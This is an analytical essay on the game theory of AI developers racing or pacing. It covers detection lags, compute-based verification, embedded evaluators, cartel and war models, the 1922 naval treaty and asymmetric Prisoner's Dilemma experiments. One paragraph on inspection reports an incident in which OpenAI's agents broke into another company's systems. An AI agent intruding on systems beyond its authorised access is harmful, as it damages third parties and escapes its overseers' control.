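The follower may worry less about a catastrophe than the leader does. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader may pause while the follower sprints ahead. The follower stops sprinting if it comes to believe a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, but not if its supply of chips is restricted. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, a leader in the middle range would have no reason to wait for such a follower, because the follower wouldn't stop after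 catching up. Sharing evidence about the danger with a rival might therefore do more for peace than trying to hold the rival back.

### Does safety research make pacing easier?

Faster safety research favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It lets firms move faster while they stay on the threshold, so they give up less by pacing. With a constant hazard, raising g from 1/2 to 3/4 would halve both cutoffs, to 0.25 and 0.5. A hazard of 0.9 would then rule out permanent racing. But if the hazard rises steadily and slowly enough with distance above the threshold, permanent racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances at almost the maximum speed.

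Gan finds that better safety research can encourage labs to race. If a month of safety research produced 25 per cent more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs did not speed up. But they would respond by raising the share of computing power they put into capability research from 50 to 61 per cent, so the chance would fall only to 66 per cent. Across several such improvements, this response cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain in safety.

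In both models, safety research continues at the same rate when developers slow down. That may be too optimistic. If researchers need the most capable systems to discover what can go wrong with them, a pause would delay safety research too. Gan finds that if no safety knowledge accumulates at all, slowing down only prolongs the period of danger, and even labs acting together would have no reason to do it. A pause might instead free staff and computing power for safety work, but Fudenberg and Koh's firms can't make that choice because the speed of safety research is fixed. If they could, each would benefit from the other's safety research and might leave the work to the other, so an agreement might have to specify how much safety work each developer does as well as how fast each may develop AI.

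## How much must rivals know about each other?

A developer can only punish a breach that it has noticed. In the previous section's pacing model, each firm sees its rival's capabilities immediately, so neither can get ahead in secret. Real developers work on new systems privately, and rivals may not learn about them until release. The detection lag, the time between a breach and its discovery, determines how long a defector can race while its rival still holds back.

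### The gain from racing unseen

The leader in the earlier example has a T of 9, an R of 3, a P of 1 and a discount factor of 0.8. If the follower discovers a breach after one period, defecting is worth 13 to the leader, less than the 15 it gets from keeping the peace. If discovery takes two periods, the leader collects 9 twice before the punishment starts, and defecting is worth 19.4.

A developer that could race unseen for k periods keeps the peace if

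δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor from before, which assumed discovery after one period. With a longer lag, the critical discount factor is the kth root of that number:

| Periods before discovery | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

At a discount factor of 0.8, the follower would keep the peace even if it could hide a breach for three periods, but the leader would defect if it could hide a breach for two periods. The follower therefore needs to monitor the leader much more closely than the leader needs to monitor the follower. Equal inspections would also work, but only if they were strict enough to deter the leader.

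Fudenberg and Koh add a lag to their model by supposing that each firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time L, until the firm deploys it. If one firm races at speed 1 while its rival keeps to a slower speed g, the racing firm is L(1 − g) ahead when the rival finds out. The rival then races too, but the gap never closes because both firms are now moving at top speed. If g is 1/2 and L is one year, the firm that raced first gains a permanent lead equal to six months of full-speed progress.

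Whether this tempts a firm depends on how two payoffs compare. Pacing forever is worth P(0) = 1 / (r − g(α − β)) for each unit of current profit, where r is the discount rate and α and β measure how much a firm's profit responds to its own progress and its rival's. Racing unseen is worth

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ exp[−(r − α + βg)s − Λ(s)] ds + exp[β(1 − g)L] × ∫_L^∞ exp[−(r − α + β)s − Λ(s)] ds

Here s is the time since the defector's first secret progress went into use, and Λ(s) is the danger that has built up by then. The first part is what the defector gains while its rival still paces. The second is what it gains once both race, multiplied by a factor that reflects its lasting lead. The critical lag L* satisfies B(L*) = P(0). At intermediate risk, pacing survives only if L is no longer than L*.

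With the earlier values (α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and r = 3) and a constant hazard above the safety threshold, the critical lag is:

| Hazard | L* | In years, if firms discount at 10 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing fails at any lag | |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 5.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 18 |
| 1 or more | Pacing survives any lag | |

These limits look long because a racing firm on this scale adds only about 7 per cent a year to its profit. If growth, danger and discounting all ran ten times as fast, each limit would be a tenth as long. At a hazard of 0.6, the peace would then fail once the lag exceeded about three months.

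The lag doesn't matter at either extreme. Below a hazard of 0.5, both firms prefer racing to peace, and at 1 or more, neither needs the threat of punishment to keep pacing. Fudenberg and Koh's result doesn't cover the case where the hazard keeps rising above the threshold and eventually passes the upper cutoff while the effective hazard is still below that cutoff. A firm that discovered a breach might then be too afraid to race in response, which would weaken the threat of punishment.

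Short lags permit peace but don't guarantee it, since two level firms that expect each other to race will do so whatever the lag.

The model also assumes that hidden systems are harmless until their owners deploy them. Yet two firms that keep their deployed systems exactly at the safety threshold already have internal systems that exceed it by gL. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that some of the most severe risks of losing control of AI may arise inside a company, often long before release. If so, secret racing is less attractive than the model suggests, because the defector faces the danger before it earns anything. But an agreement that covered only released models would leave much of that danger unaddressed.

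### When neither firm wants to stop first

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two identical firms that advance at full speed, each choosing only when to stop for good. The model treats disaster as lying at some unknown level of technology, so the danger comes from developing new capabilities. Once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

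If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the more advanced one never goes beyond a ceiling, the point where one more step would raise profit by 1 per cent for either of two equally advanced firms but also carry a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. A firm can safely stop there because its rival will see it stop and will not find it worthwhile to continue alone. At least one firm goes as far as a monopolist would, which sets a floor. In one example, where technology lowers the firms' production costs, the floor is 0.511 and the ceiling is 0.588, so competition takes the technology at most 15 per cent further than a monopolist would.

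This ceiling assumes that stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could restart, the threat of restarting might sustain a race beyond the ceiling or support an earlier stop. AI developers can restart, so each would have to keep checking that its rivals hadn't.

If news of a stop takes a random time to reach the other firm, the firm that stopped falls further behind and the danger continues until the news arrives. If the average delay is long enough, stopping first is worse than racing forever, and there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Even then, there are also equilibria in which both firms stop.

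In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, a permanent race would end in disaster after one unit of time on average. For each unit of current profit, racing forever is worth 1.18 and stopping together is worth 10. Because stopping together is worth so much more, racing forever is self-enforcing only if news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average. With shorter delays, both firms eventually stop, but each would like the other to stop first, because the second to stop gets slightly ahead. Faster news reduces this advantage. When the delay is short, the expected distance the firms go beyond the ceiling shrinks at least roughly in proportion to it.

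Doubt about the rival is more damaging. Suppose each firm might be of a type that never stops, whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh call this type crazy, but a sane rival that thought the danger was negligible would behave in the same way. Consider a firm that sees only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. In the same example, its options are worth:

| Average delay | Stop on an agreed date | Wait for news that the rival stopped on that date | Stop first and hope the rival follows | Race forever |
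|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When the average delay is 3, willing firms can both stop on the agreed date. A firm that waited for confirmation would continue a dangerous race long after its rival had stopped, so it prefers to stop as agreed.

When the detection delay falls to 1, waiting for confirmation becomes safer, so each firm would rather wait and let the other take the risk. But if both wait, no confirmation ever comes. Faster detection therefore removes the early stop, and because stopping first is still worse than racing, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

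At 0.5, a willing rival would follow so quickly that stopping first becomes slightly better than racing forever. One firm can then stop first and the other follow, so an early stop is possible again. But two willing firms may still never stop. Fudenberg and Koh's upper limit on the chance of this is about 90 per cent at this point, and it falls as trust rises.

In this example, faster detection breaks up an early stop only if firms think the chance that their rival is willing to stop is between about 7 and 12 per cent. Above that range, an early stop is possible at any speed of detection. Below about 5 per cent, even instant detection can't prevent a race. These percentages are low because a joint stop is worth so much more than a race, and they would be higher if the danger were milder. Two developers that each suspect the other of being reckless may therefore gain little from monitoring,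 or even lose from it, unless it is very fast.

### Does it help to know who is ahead?

In some models, rivals are safer when they know less about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 after a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets something between 0 and 1, or as little as 0 if the teams are bitter enemies.

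For two such enemies with a maximum capability of 2, the chance of disaster rises as they know more about capabilities. If neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, both play safe and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent. If each knows both capabilities, it is 42 per cent.

When teams know each other's capabilities, the stronger one cuts safety if its rival is close behind. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, because a strong team expects to win without taking them. The winner is then less likely to be reckless, because a weak team wins only when its rival is also weak.

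But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. If the teams are less hostile, valuing a rival's safe victory half as much as their own, and the maximum capability is 1, the chance of disaster is 56 per cent with private knowledge and 42 per cent with public knowledge. Total ignorance is still the safest case, but it isn't an option for companies that test their own models.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck, and find that making capabilities public is usually safer than keeping them private, except when a small lead makes winning much more likely. In their main example, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, and secrecy becomes safer once a lead of 0.1 in performance gives a team more than about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

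Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, and the United States, believing it was far behind, built missiles rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without starting a race. The paper gives only one case for each combination of open or secret capabilities and small or large gaps, so the cases do not test the model. The missile case also involved a false belief, which better information could have corrected.

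These findings are compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's because the two concern different kinds of knowledge. In the older models, teams and states choose their safety level once, so they can't make a conditional promise or respond to a breach. They can learn only how capable their rival is. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm also needs to know what its rival is doing, such as whether it is still pacing.

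A developer can punish a breach if it knows whether its rivals are complying. But learning how capable they are can tempt it to commit a breach itself, if it discovers that a rival is just behind it or close enough to overtake.

An agreement could let developers check each other's compliance while revealing little about how far apart they are. Suppose the safety norm sets a limit on capability, and an inspector tells each developer only whether the other is within it. The leader would learn that the follower was complying, but not whether it was one month behind or twelve.

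The two kinds of knowledge can't be separated completely. Everyone would know the most that a compliant rival could have, and a report of a breach would reveal that somebody had moved ahead. A leader deciding whether to slow down would also want some idea of the gap, because when the risk is intermediate it won't wait for a follower that is too far behind. But a rough estimate at the start might be enough, without updates on the follower's progress.

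### What could an inspector check?

Anyone with access to a released model can test it, but by then its developer may have had it for a long time. Testing a finished model shortly before release shortens that delay only a little. Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, because those problems arose much earlier in development. To shorten the delay substantially, an inspector would need to see internal models and the training runs that produce them.

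Large training runs need many chips working together, so inspectors have something physical to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways for a developer to show that its chips are not part of a forbidden run. The developer can make the chips unable to take part in one, for instance by dividing them into small groups whose outside connections are too slow for the constant exchange of updates that joint training usually requires. Or it can show what the chips are doing instead, by keeping a register of workloads and letting a data centre that both sides trust re-run some of them.

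An operator could still hide chips or falsify its records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore proposes overlapping checks, including taps on data-centre networks and sensors that measure how much power the chips draw. Some of these checks are meant to reveal undeclared clusters of chips.

The leader would usually have to open more of its operations than the follower. Suppose a forbidden run takes 2 million chip-hours a month. A leader with 20 million chip-hours a month has to account for more than 90 per cent of them to show that it isn't doing one, while a follower with 4 million has to account for just over half. This fits the incentives in the earlier example, where the leader needed closer watching, but the leader might resent the unequal burden.

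Limits on computing power are also an imperfect substitute for limits on capability. Sytsma cites an estimate that software improves fast enough to be equivalent to doubling computing power every six months. At that rate, a developer could stay within a fixed limit and still get four times as much from its chips after a year. The limit would have to fall over time, or inspectors would have to test the models as well.

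By late 2026, researchers had worked out many of these methods on paper. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews the technical feasibility of ways to enforce a limit on computing power. It covers only specialised AI chips and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Fudenberg and Koh report that the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need, so they evidently did not think the tools were ready.

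Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work with a company's internal systems, had begun inspections inside companies. Fudenberg and Koh suggest they could reveal progress before deployment and so shorten the lag. In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, except to model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR can publish its findings on risk, with narrow redactions that it may publicly dispute.

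This still falls short of checking compliance on a rival's behalf. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what may be too commercially sensitive to make public. A rival would need that information to check whether Anthropic was pacing. An evaluator could solve this by reporting only whether the company had stayed within an agreed limit, but METR's job is to assess risk, not to check such a limit. A rival might also distrust an evaluator that Anthropic had chosen. Reuters notes that experts have raised this concern about both Anthropic and OpenAI.

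Outside assessors' access also differs between companies. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the agreements gave less than the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. A less open developer can race undetected for longer, and the peace is most at risk when that developer also has more to gain from racing.

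## What do theories of cartels and war say about unequal rivals?

Like AI developers now, firms that fix prices and states that limit their weapons have long had to keep agreements that no court will enforce, and the parties are seldom equal. Economists have studied cartels most closely and have found that inequality usually makes them harder to sustain. Theories of war disagree more about the effect of inequality.

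### Can a small firm punish a large one?

A cartel member that undercuts the others takes some of their customers until they respond with a price war. The gain from undercutting and the damage from a price war both depend on how much each firm can produce.

Compte, Jenny and Rey (2003), in *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion*, model firms with no production costs and buyers who will each pay up to 1 for one unit. Suppose there are 100 buyers and two firms that can produce 125 units between them. The cartel charges 1 and divides the buyers in proportion to capacity. The larger firm then earns:

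| Capacities | In the cartel | By undercutting | In a price war | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5 and 62.5 | 50 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| 75 and 50 | 60 | 75 | 50 | 0.6 |
| 100 and 25 | 80 | 100 | 75 | 0.8 |

When the capacities are 75 and 50, the smaller firm can supply only 50 buyers, however low its price. The other 50 must still buy from the larger firm, which can charge them the full price. A price war therefore can't push the larger firm's profit below 50. The larger firm gains 15 by undercutting and loses only 10 in each later period. The smaller its rival gets, the more it gains by breaking the agreement and the less it loses afterwards.

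Compte and colleagues find that if the smaller firms together can't serve the whole market, the critical discount factor is the largest firm's share of total capacity. (They count only the capacity a firm could use if it served every buyer, and consider agreements in which each firm keeps a constant share of the market.) Dividing the market in proportion to capacity achieves this, and no other division makes a cartel easier to sustain. In the middle row of the table, a proportional division gives both firms a critical discount factor of 0.6, although the larger would gain 15 by undercutting and the smaller 10. If each firm had 50 buyers instead, the larger would gain 25 by undercutting and lose nothing in the price war, so the cartel would fail.

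If the smaller firms can serve the whole market without the largest, they can drive its profit to zero, and how a given total capacity is divided stops mattering. In a market of 100 units, three firms with capacities of 60, 60 and 100 need a discount factor of about 0.55 to sustain collusion, and so do three with 70, 70 and 80. Inequality can even help them collude if there is a lot of spare capacity. Three firms with 80 each need 0.58, but firms with 50, 50 and 140 need only 0.5, because the largest has 40 units that it could never sell.

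What matters in this model is whether the weaker firms can take the strongest firm's customers. They can do so without being its equals.

### Which firm cheats first?

A large firm isn't always the one most tempted to cheat. *Tacit Collusion, Cost Asymmetries, and Mergers* (Vasconcelos, 2005) studies firms that choose how much to produce and hold different shares of an asset that affects their costs. In this model, a merger that makes these holdings more unequal hinders collusion.

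Suppose that in such a market the price is 90 minus total output, and a firm with a share k of the asset pays q²/(2k) to produce q units. One firm has 80 per cent of the asset and the other has 20 per cent. They maximize their joint profit when the larger firm produces 24 units and earns 1,080, and the smaller firm produces 6 units and earns 270.

Secretly producing more for one period could raise the small firm's profit by 15 per cent but the large firm's by only 0.5 per cent, because extra output lowers the price of everything a firm sells, and the large firm sells much more. The threat of returning to ordinary competition would not deter the small firm, because it would then earn about 303 per period, more than it earns in the cartel.

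The cartel therefore needs a harsher punishment. Suppose both firms flood the market for one period, producing 48 and 12 units, so that neither makes any profit, and then resume cooperating. If either firm refuses, they repeat the punishment in the next period. The large firm is now more tempted to refuse. It could earn 936 in the punishment period by cutting its output, while the small firm could earn only 126. The large firm will carry out the punishment only if its discount factor is at least 0.87, compared with 0.47 for the small firm. If the two firms were equal, each would need 0.67.

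In a cartel, the large firm is likely to cheat when a price war can't hurt it much. The small firm is likely to cheat when it would gain a lot of business and the large firm doesn't want to fight a price war. AI developers might have both problems. A leader might race because the follower can't do much in response, and the follower might steal because the leader doesn't want to abandon pacing to punish it.

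### Are real cartels equal?

The evidence depends on the kind of collusion. In tacit collusion, firms keep prices high without agreeing to do so. When the European Commission has found it in merger cases, the market has usually had two fairly equal firms. Cartels with explicit agreements have often had more members and much greater differences between them.

Davies and Olczak point out in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* that the repeated-game model fits tacit collusion more easily than overt collusion. This makes sense because firms that can't talk have to guess what terms their rivals will accept, and an equal split is an easy guess. Firms that negotiate can settle on unequal terms.

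Many convicted cartels had a leader substantially larger than its rivals, according to Ganslandt, Persson and Vasconcelos in *Asymmetric Cartels*. They suggest that running a cartel has a cost that the members can't easily divide, and that a large firm gains enough from the cartel to pay it. In their later paper, *Endogenous Mergers and Collusion in Asymmetric Market Structures* (2012), moderate inequality favours collusion most, because the leader has to be large enough to cover the cost but the small firms must still get enough to stay in.

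Convicted cartels are evidence that explicit agreements between unequal firms can work for a while. They don't show that inequality helps, because courts see only the cartels that formed and were discovered. We don't know how many unequal groups of firms tried to agree and failed. Still, an agreement between AI developers would be explicit, and inspections would be expensive, so convicted cartels may be a better guide than the standard model of tacit collusion.

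### Why do unequal states fight?

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war harms both sides. If they could foresee the likely result, they could agree on a similar division of what they are disputing and avoid that harm.

Suppose two states dispute an asset that yields 100 a year forever. At a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth 1,000 today. The winner of a war would get all of it, and fighting would cost each side 50. If one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, war is worth 850 to it and 50 to the other side. Both would therefore rather settle than fight if the stronger side got between 850 and 950. If they were equally strong, both would rather settle if each got between 450 and 550. The imbalance changes the terms they would accept, but the range of acceptable settlements is 100 wide in both cases.

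A sudden change in strength can remove that room. Suppose the two sides are equal today, but from next year one will have a 90 per cent chance of winning. If the declining side fights now, it can expect 450. If it waits, its rival will be able to get 850 by fighting, so the declining side can hope for at most 150 next year, which is worth 135 today. Even if it received all of this year's 100, waiting would be worth only 235, so it attacks now.

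The rising side would like to prevent this war by promising to take only half of the asset next year, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it was stronger. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that several seemingly different explanations of war share this mechanism, in which power shifts greatly and rapidly between sides that cannot make binding promises.

The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. In this example, war breaks out if the rising side's chance of winning will jump from 50 per cent to more than about 66 per cent within a year. If it instead rises by four points a year for ten years, to 90 per cent, the two sides can keep the peace by adjusting the terms annually. The rising side could begin by giving its rival 81 of the first year's 100. This would be worth as much to the rival as fighting now, when added to what the rival could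 secure next year.

As we have seen, a leader's growing temptation to defect can make cooperation break down in a repeated game. Here the follower attacks because it expects to have to accept much worse terms later, even if the leader doesn't want to start a fight.

### When does peace need equality?

*Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2021) models two sides that meet only once, so neither can threaten to retaliate later. Each side divides its resources between weapons and goods, and decides at the same time whether to attack. Part of each side's output is safe from seizure, and the winner of a war takes the rest, apart from what the fighting destroys.

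If both sides expect peace, neither needs weapons. But a side that secretly builds a few can attack its unarmed neighbour and be sure of winning. The poorer side is more tempted to do this because it has less to lose and more to take.

Suppose total resources are 100 and 80 per cent of each side's output is safe. War destroys 60 per cent of the contested output but none of the safe output. The poorer side's options are:

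| Poorer side's resources | Its payoff from peace | Its payoff from a surprise attack |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 | 30 | 32 |
| 20 | 20 | 24 |

Peace is therefore possible only if each side has at least 40. The richer side can make peace possible at more unequal splits by giving the poorer side some of its resources beforehand. If the poorer side has 30, a gift of 10 removes its reason to attack. The richer side keeps 60, more than the 58 it could expect from a war that both sides had prepared for. If the poorer side has 20, it needs a gift of 20. The richer side would again keep 60, but it could expect 66 from war, so it refuses. Once the poorer side has less than 27.5, war is the only equilibrium in which neither side chooses at random.

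Transfers can sometimes keep the peace even between very unequal sides. In this example, if war destroyed at least five-sixths of the contested output, the richer side would be willing to buy peace however poor its rival was. If war destroyed less than half, even equal sides would fight, and transfers couldn't help. So inequality rules out peace despite transfers only when war would destroy between half and five-sixths of the output.

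Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, find that peace can require inequality. In their model, two countries interact over two periods. In each period, they arm and then either fight or settle. If they settle, they divide the remaining resources in proportion to their weapons and then trade. War ends trade, and the winner takes everything in both periods without having to arm again.

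Suppose total resources are 100 in each period, the countries value both periods equally, and war destroys nothing. With a fixed amount of resources, trade would raise the consumption of two equal countries by about 45 per cent. Their total payoffs over the two periods are then roughly:

| | Settling in both periods | Arming more and attacking in the first |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal countries | 88 | 94 |
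| A country with 95 per cent of the resources | 149 | 142 |
| Its rival, with 5 per cent | 80 | 51 |

In this example, peace becomes stable only when the larger country has about 88 per cent of the resources. Equal countries fight because they spend the most on weapons, about 20 each per period, so each would save a lot by eliminating the other. A country with 5 per cent of the resources can't afford many weapons and would probably lose a war. Its large rival can stay ahead without spending much and would rather trade, so the two settle.

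The reversal occurs only when war is fairly mild and trade isn't valuable enough. Peace would be stable under any division of the countries' resources if war destroyed more than about 40 per cent of them, or if trade would raise the consumption of equal countries by at least 54 per cent. If trade would more than double that consumption, fairly equal countries could keep the peace without any weapons. The 2022 version of the paper, *International Trade and Stable Resolutions of Resource Disputes*, reports the same pattern.

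The models give different results for three reasons. First, peaceful countries have no weapons in the one-period model, so even a very poor country can win by surprise. In the two-period model, both may be armed, and a poor country can't easily defeat a rich one. Second, the two-period settlement lets the poor country use its weapons to bargain for more than it started with, while peace in the one-period model leaves everyone with what they already had. Third, only in the two-period model can a country save money later by eliminating its rival now.

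In the two-period model, peace is harder to keep when the rivals care more about the future, because the winner of a war has longer to enjoy its victory. The folk theorem implies the opposite, because it assumes the loser of one round can still punish the winner in the next.

Rivals can also differ in ability, not just in resources. Garfinkel and Syropoulos extend their model to countries that differ in how productively they use their resources, and find that these differences tend to make peace less stable. A more productive country gains more from settlement, but its gain from war rises even more. An AI leader's advantage comes partly from resources, such as chips and money, and partly from better methods. So even in this model, peace with a leader that has much better methods would not necessarily be more stable than peace between equals.

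### The Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington to limit their navies. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 each. The treaty also stopped most construction of new capital ships for ten years.

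Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage, which its naval planners thought they needed for defence, but it settled for 60, partly because an unlimited race would have been worse. The navy already took about a third of Japan's national budget, and the United States had far more money and industry. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, understood that without a treaty the gap might become much wider than 5:3.

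In return, Japan also got Article XIX, which barred the United States from building new fortifications or naval bases in the Philippines and Guam, and Britain from building them in Hong Kong. An American fleet would have had to cross the Pacific without a secure base near Japan, so Japan's position in its own region was stronger than 60 per cent of the tonnage would imply. Fearon's theory leads us to expect this kind of bargain when an imbalance is fixed and both sides can see it.

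The United States, the leader, did not break the treaty, although it could have built the most ships. Congress did not much want to pay for more battleships, so the country had less to gain from a race than its industry would suggest. For most of the 1920s it also lagged behind Britain and Japan in building new cruisers, although the treaty let it build as many as it liked. A leader's temptation to break an agreement depends on both the size of its advantage and what it wants to do with it.

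The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide, so a rival would normally have had time to respond before a secret ship was ready for battle. Smaller breaches were easier, and several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the limit of 10,000 tons per ship.

The main competition shifted to ships whose numbers the treaty did not limit, especially cruisers. Another treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited those too, allowing Japan about 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, about 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines. Many Japanese naval officers thought these limits humiliating and dangerous, and later that year a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted them.

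In 1934 Japan demanded an equal limit on total tonnage. The United States refused, because it had two oceans to defend and equal fleets would have made Japan dominant in the western Pacific. The two governments disagreed about whether parity meant equal fleets or equal security. That December, Japan gave the two years' notice the treaty required, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

The smaller party therefore ended the agreement, which fits the cost model of cartels better than the capacity model. But Japan's aims had changed since 1922. After it occupied Manchuria in 1931, its leaders planned for a larger empire and cared less about good relations with the United States. Japan's position was also weakening under the same terms, because in 1934 Congress authorised the US Navy to build up to its treaty limits. Powell's theory could explain why this made Japan impatient, but the Japanese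 navy had objected to the ratio from the beginning.

His mechanism is easier to see in events after the treaty ended. In July 1940, Congress voted to expand the American fleet by about 70 per cent. Japanese planners could see that their chances in a war would get much worse within a few years, and this helped persuade them to attack in December 1941.

### What carries over to AI developers?

The lesson about capacity applies fairly directly to AI developers, who need chips to run models for customers as well as to train them. If an agreement collapsed, a follower short of chips couldn't serve many of the leader's customers, even if its model were as good and much cheaper. The leader would keep most of its income, as the large firm does in a price war. But a follower could avoid this limit by publishing its weights, which would let any company with chips offer the model. Unlike a small manufacturer,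 it can use other firms' capacity to punish the leader.

Sudden shifts in power may be more dangerous for AI than for navies. A fleet takes years to build and rivals can count its ships, whereas a breakthrough in training methods could change two developers' positions within months, before anyone outside the company knew about it. Developers can renegotiate their terms if the gap grows gradually, but a follower that expects the leader to pull far ahead all at once has a reason to race or steal while it still can. A false rumour of a breakthrough might have the same effect.

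The surprise attack in the one-period model looks somewhat like the theft of weights, since in both cases a weaker party can gain a lot quickly while losing little. But a thief only copies the weights, so the leader can still retaliate, which leaves more room for deterrence than conquest does. Two companies also can't seize each other's assets by force, so the savings from eliminating a rival apply only if one of them can win the market permanently.

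War and unsafe racing both destroy value. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's two models, peace is easier to keep when war would be more destructive. But the countries in these models know how much a war would destroy, while AI developers disagree about how dangerous racing is.

The naval treaty limited ships that were large, slow to build and easy to count. Computing power is the closest equivalent in AI, but developers could get around a limit on it by improving their algorithms, much as the navies turned to cruisers. The treaty's two-year notice period was short compared with the time it took to build a fleet of battleships, but in AI it would cover several generations of models, so a developer might refuse to stay bound for that long. A much shorter notice period could still give its rival time to respond.

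## How do people and AI models behave when one side is ahead?

Each cartel or naval treaty happens only once, and its members differ in many ways. In a laboratory, researchers can give one player better payoffs, keep everything else the same, and repeat the game with many pairs. Some have also had people, and then language models, play a simplified AI race.

### Unequal pay in the Prisoner's Dilemma

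*Asymmetric payoffs in simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma games* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2007) found that unequal payoffs reduced cooperation when both players chose at the same time. When players moved in turn, cooperation was most common if the player with the worse payoffs moved first. In a 2006 working paper of the same title, players could also refuse to play. When payoffs were unequal, this option increased cooperation among those who played, but only if the player with the worse payoffs moved first. The pacing agreement described earlier uses the opposite order, since the leader stops first and the follower stops once it has caught up.

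Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud (2007), in *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, studied longer relationships. They had 54 students at the University of Bonn play 40 rounds, each with the same partner throughout. Both players knew all the payoffs, and one set was exactly one and a half times the other:

| | T | R | P | S | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
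| Higher-paid player | 18 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lower-paid player | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

In nine pairs both players had the lower payoffs, in nine both had the higher payoffs, and in nine one player had each. The critical discount factor is the same for both sets of payoffs, so by that measure cooperation should be no harder in a mixed pair than in an equal one. (Strictly, every player should defect throughout, because they all knew which round was the last.) But players cooperated 70 per cent of the time in the lower-paid pairs, 59 per cent in the higher-paid pairs and only 39 per cent in the mixed pairs. Eleven of the 18 equal pairs had a run of more than 20 rounds of mutual cooperation, compared with one of the nine mixed pairs. With so few pairs the statistical evidence is modest, with a one-sided p-value of 0.047 for the difference in cooperation between mixed and equal pairs.

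The higher-paid player had more to gain from a single defection, 6 compared with 4. But after a round of mutual cooperation in the mixed pairs, the lower-paid player defected alone nine times and the higher-paid player twice. The higher-paid player also tried more often to restart cooperation after both had defected, 28 times compared with 11. These counts come from only a few pairs, and the difference in attempts to restart cooperation is not statistically significant.

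The lower-paid players may have disliked earning less than their partners. One participant said their goal was to maximise profits on condition that both players received the same. A mixed pair could have averaged 9 each if the higher-paid player had always cooperated and the lower-paid one had defected every fourth round, but no pair managed this. One pair took turns defecting for the last 20 rounds and averaged 9 and 6, less than the 12 and 8 they would have earned by both cooperating.

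Several older experiments that Beckenkamp and colleagues review also found less cooperation when payoffs were unequal. In 1973, Sheposh and Gallo had 80 people play 50 rounds and tripled one player's payoffs in the unequal games. Cooperation fell from 39 per cent in the equal games to 31 per cent in the unequal ones, mainly because the lower-paid players cooperated only 25 per cent of the time. In 1974, Talley found that telling players each other's payoffs increased cooperation in equal games and reduced it in unequal ones, as one would expect if the comparison itself bothered them. Croson's 1999 experiment also found that unequal pay lowered cooperation overall, but it found no significant difference between the better-paid and worse-paid players.

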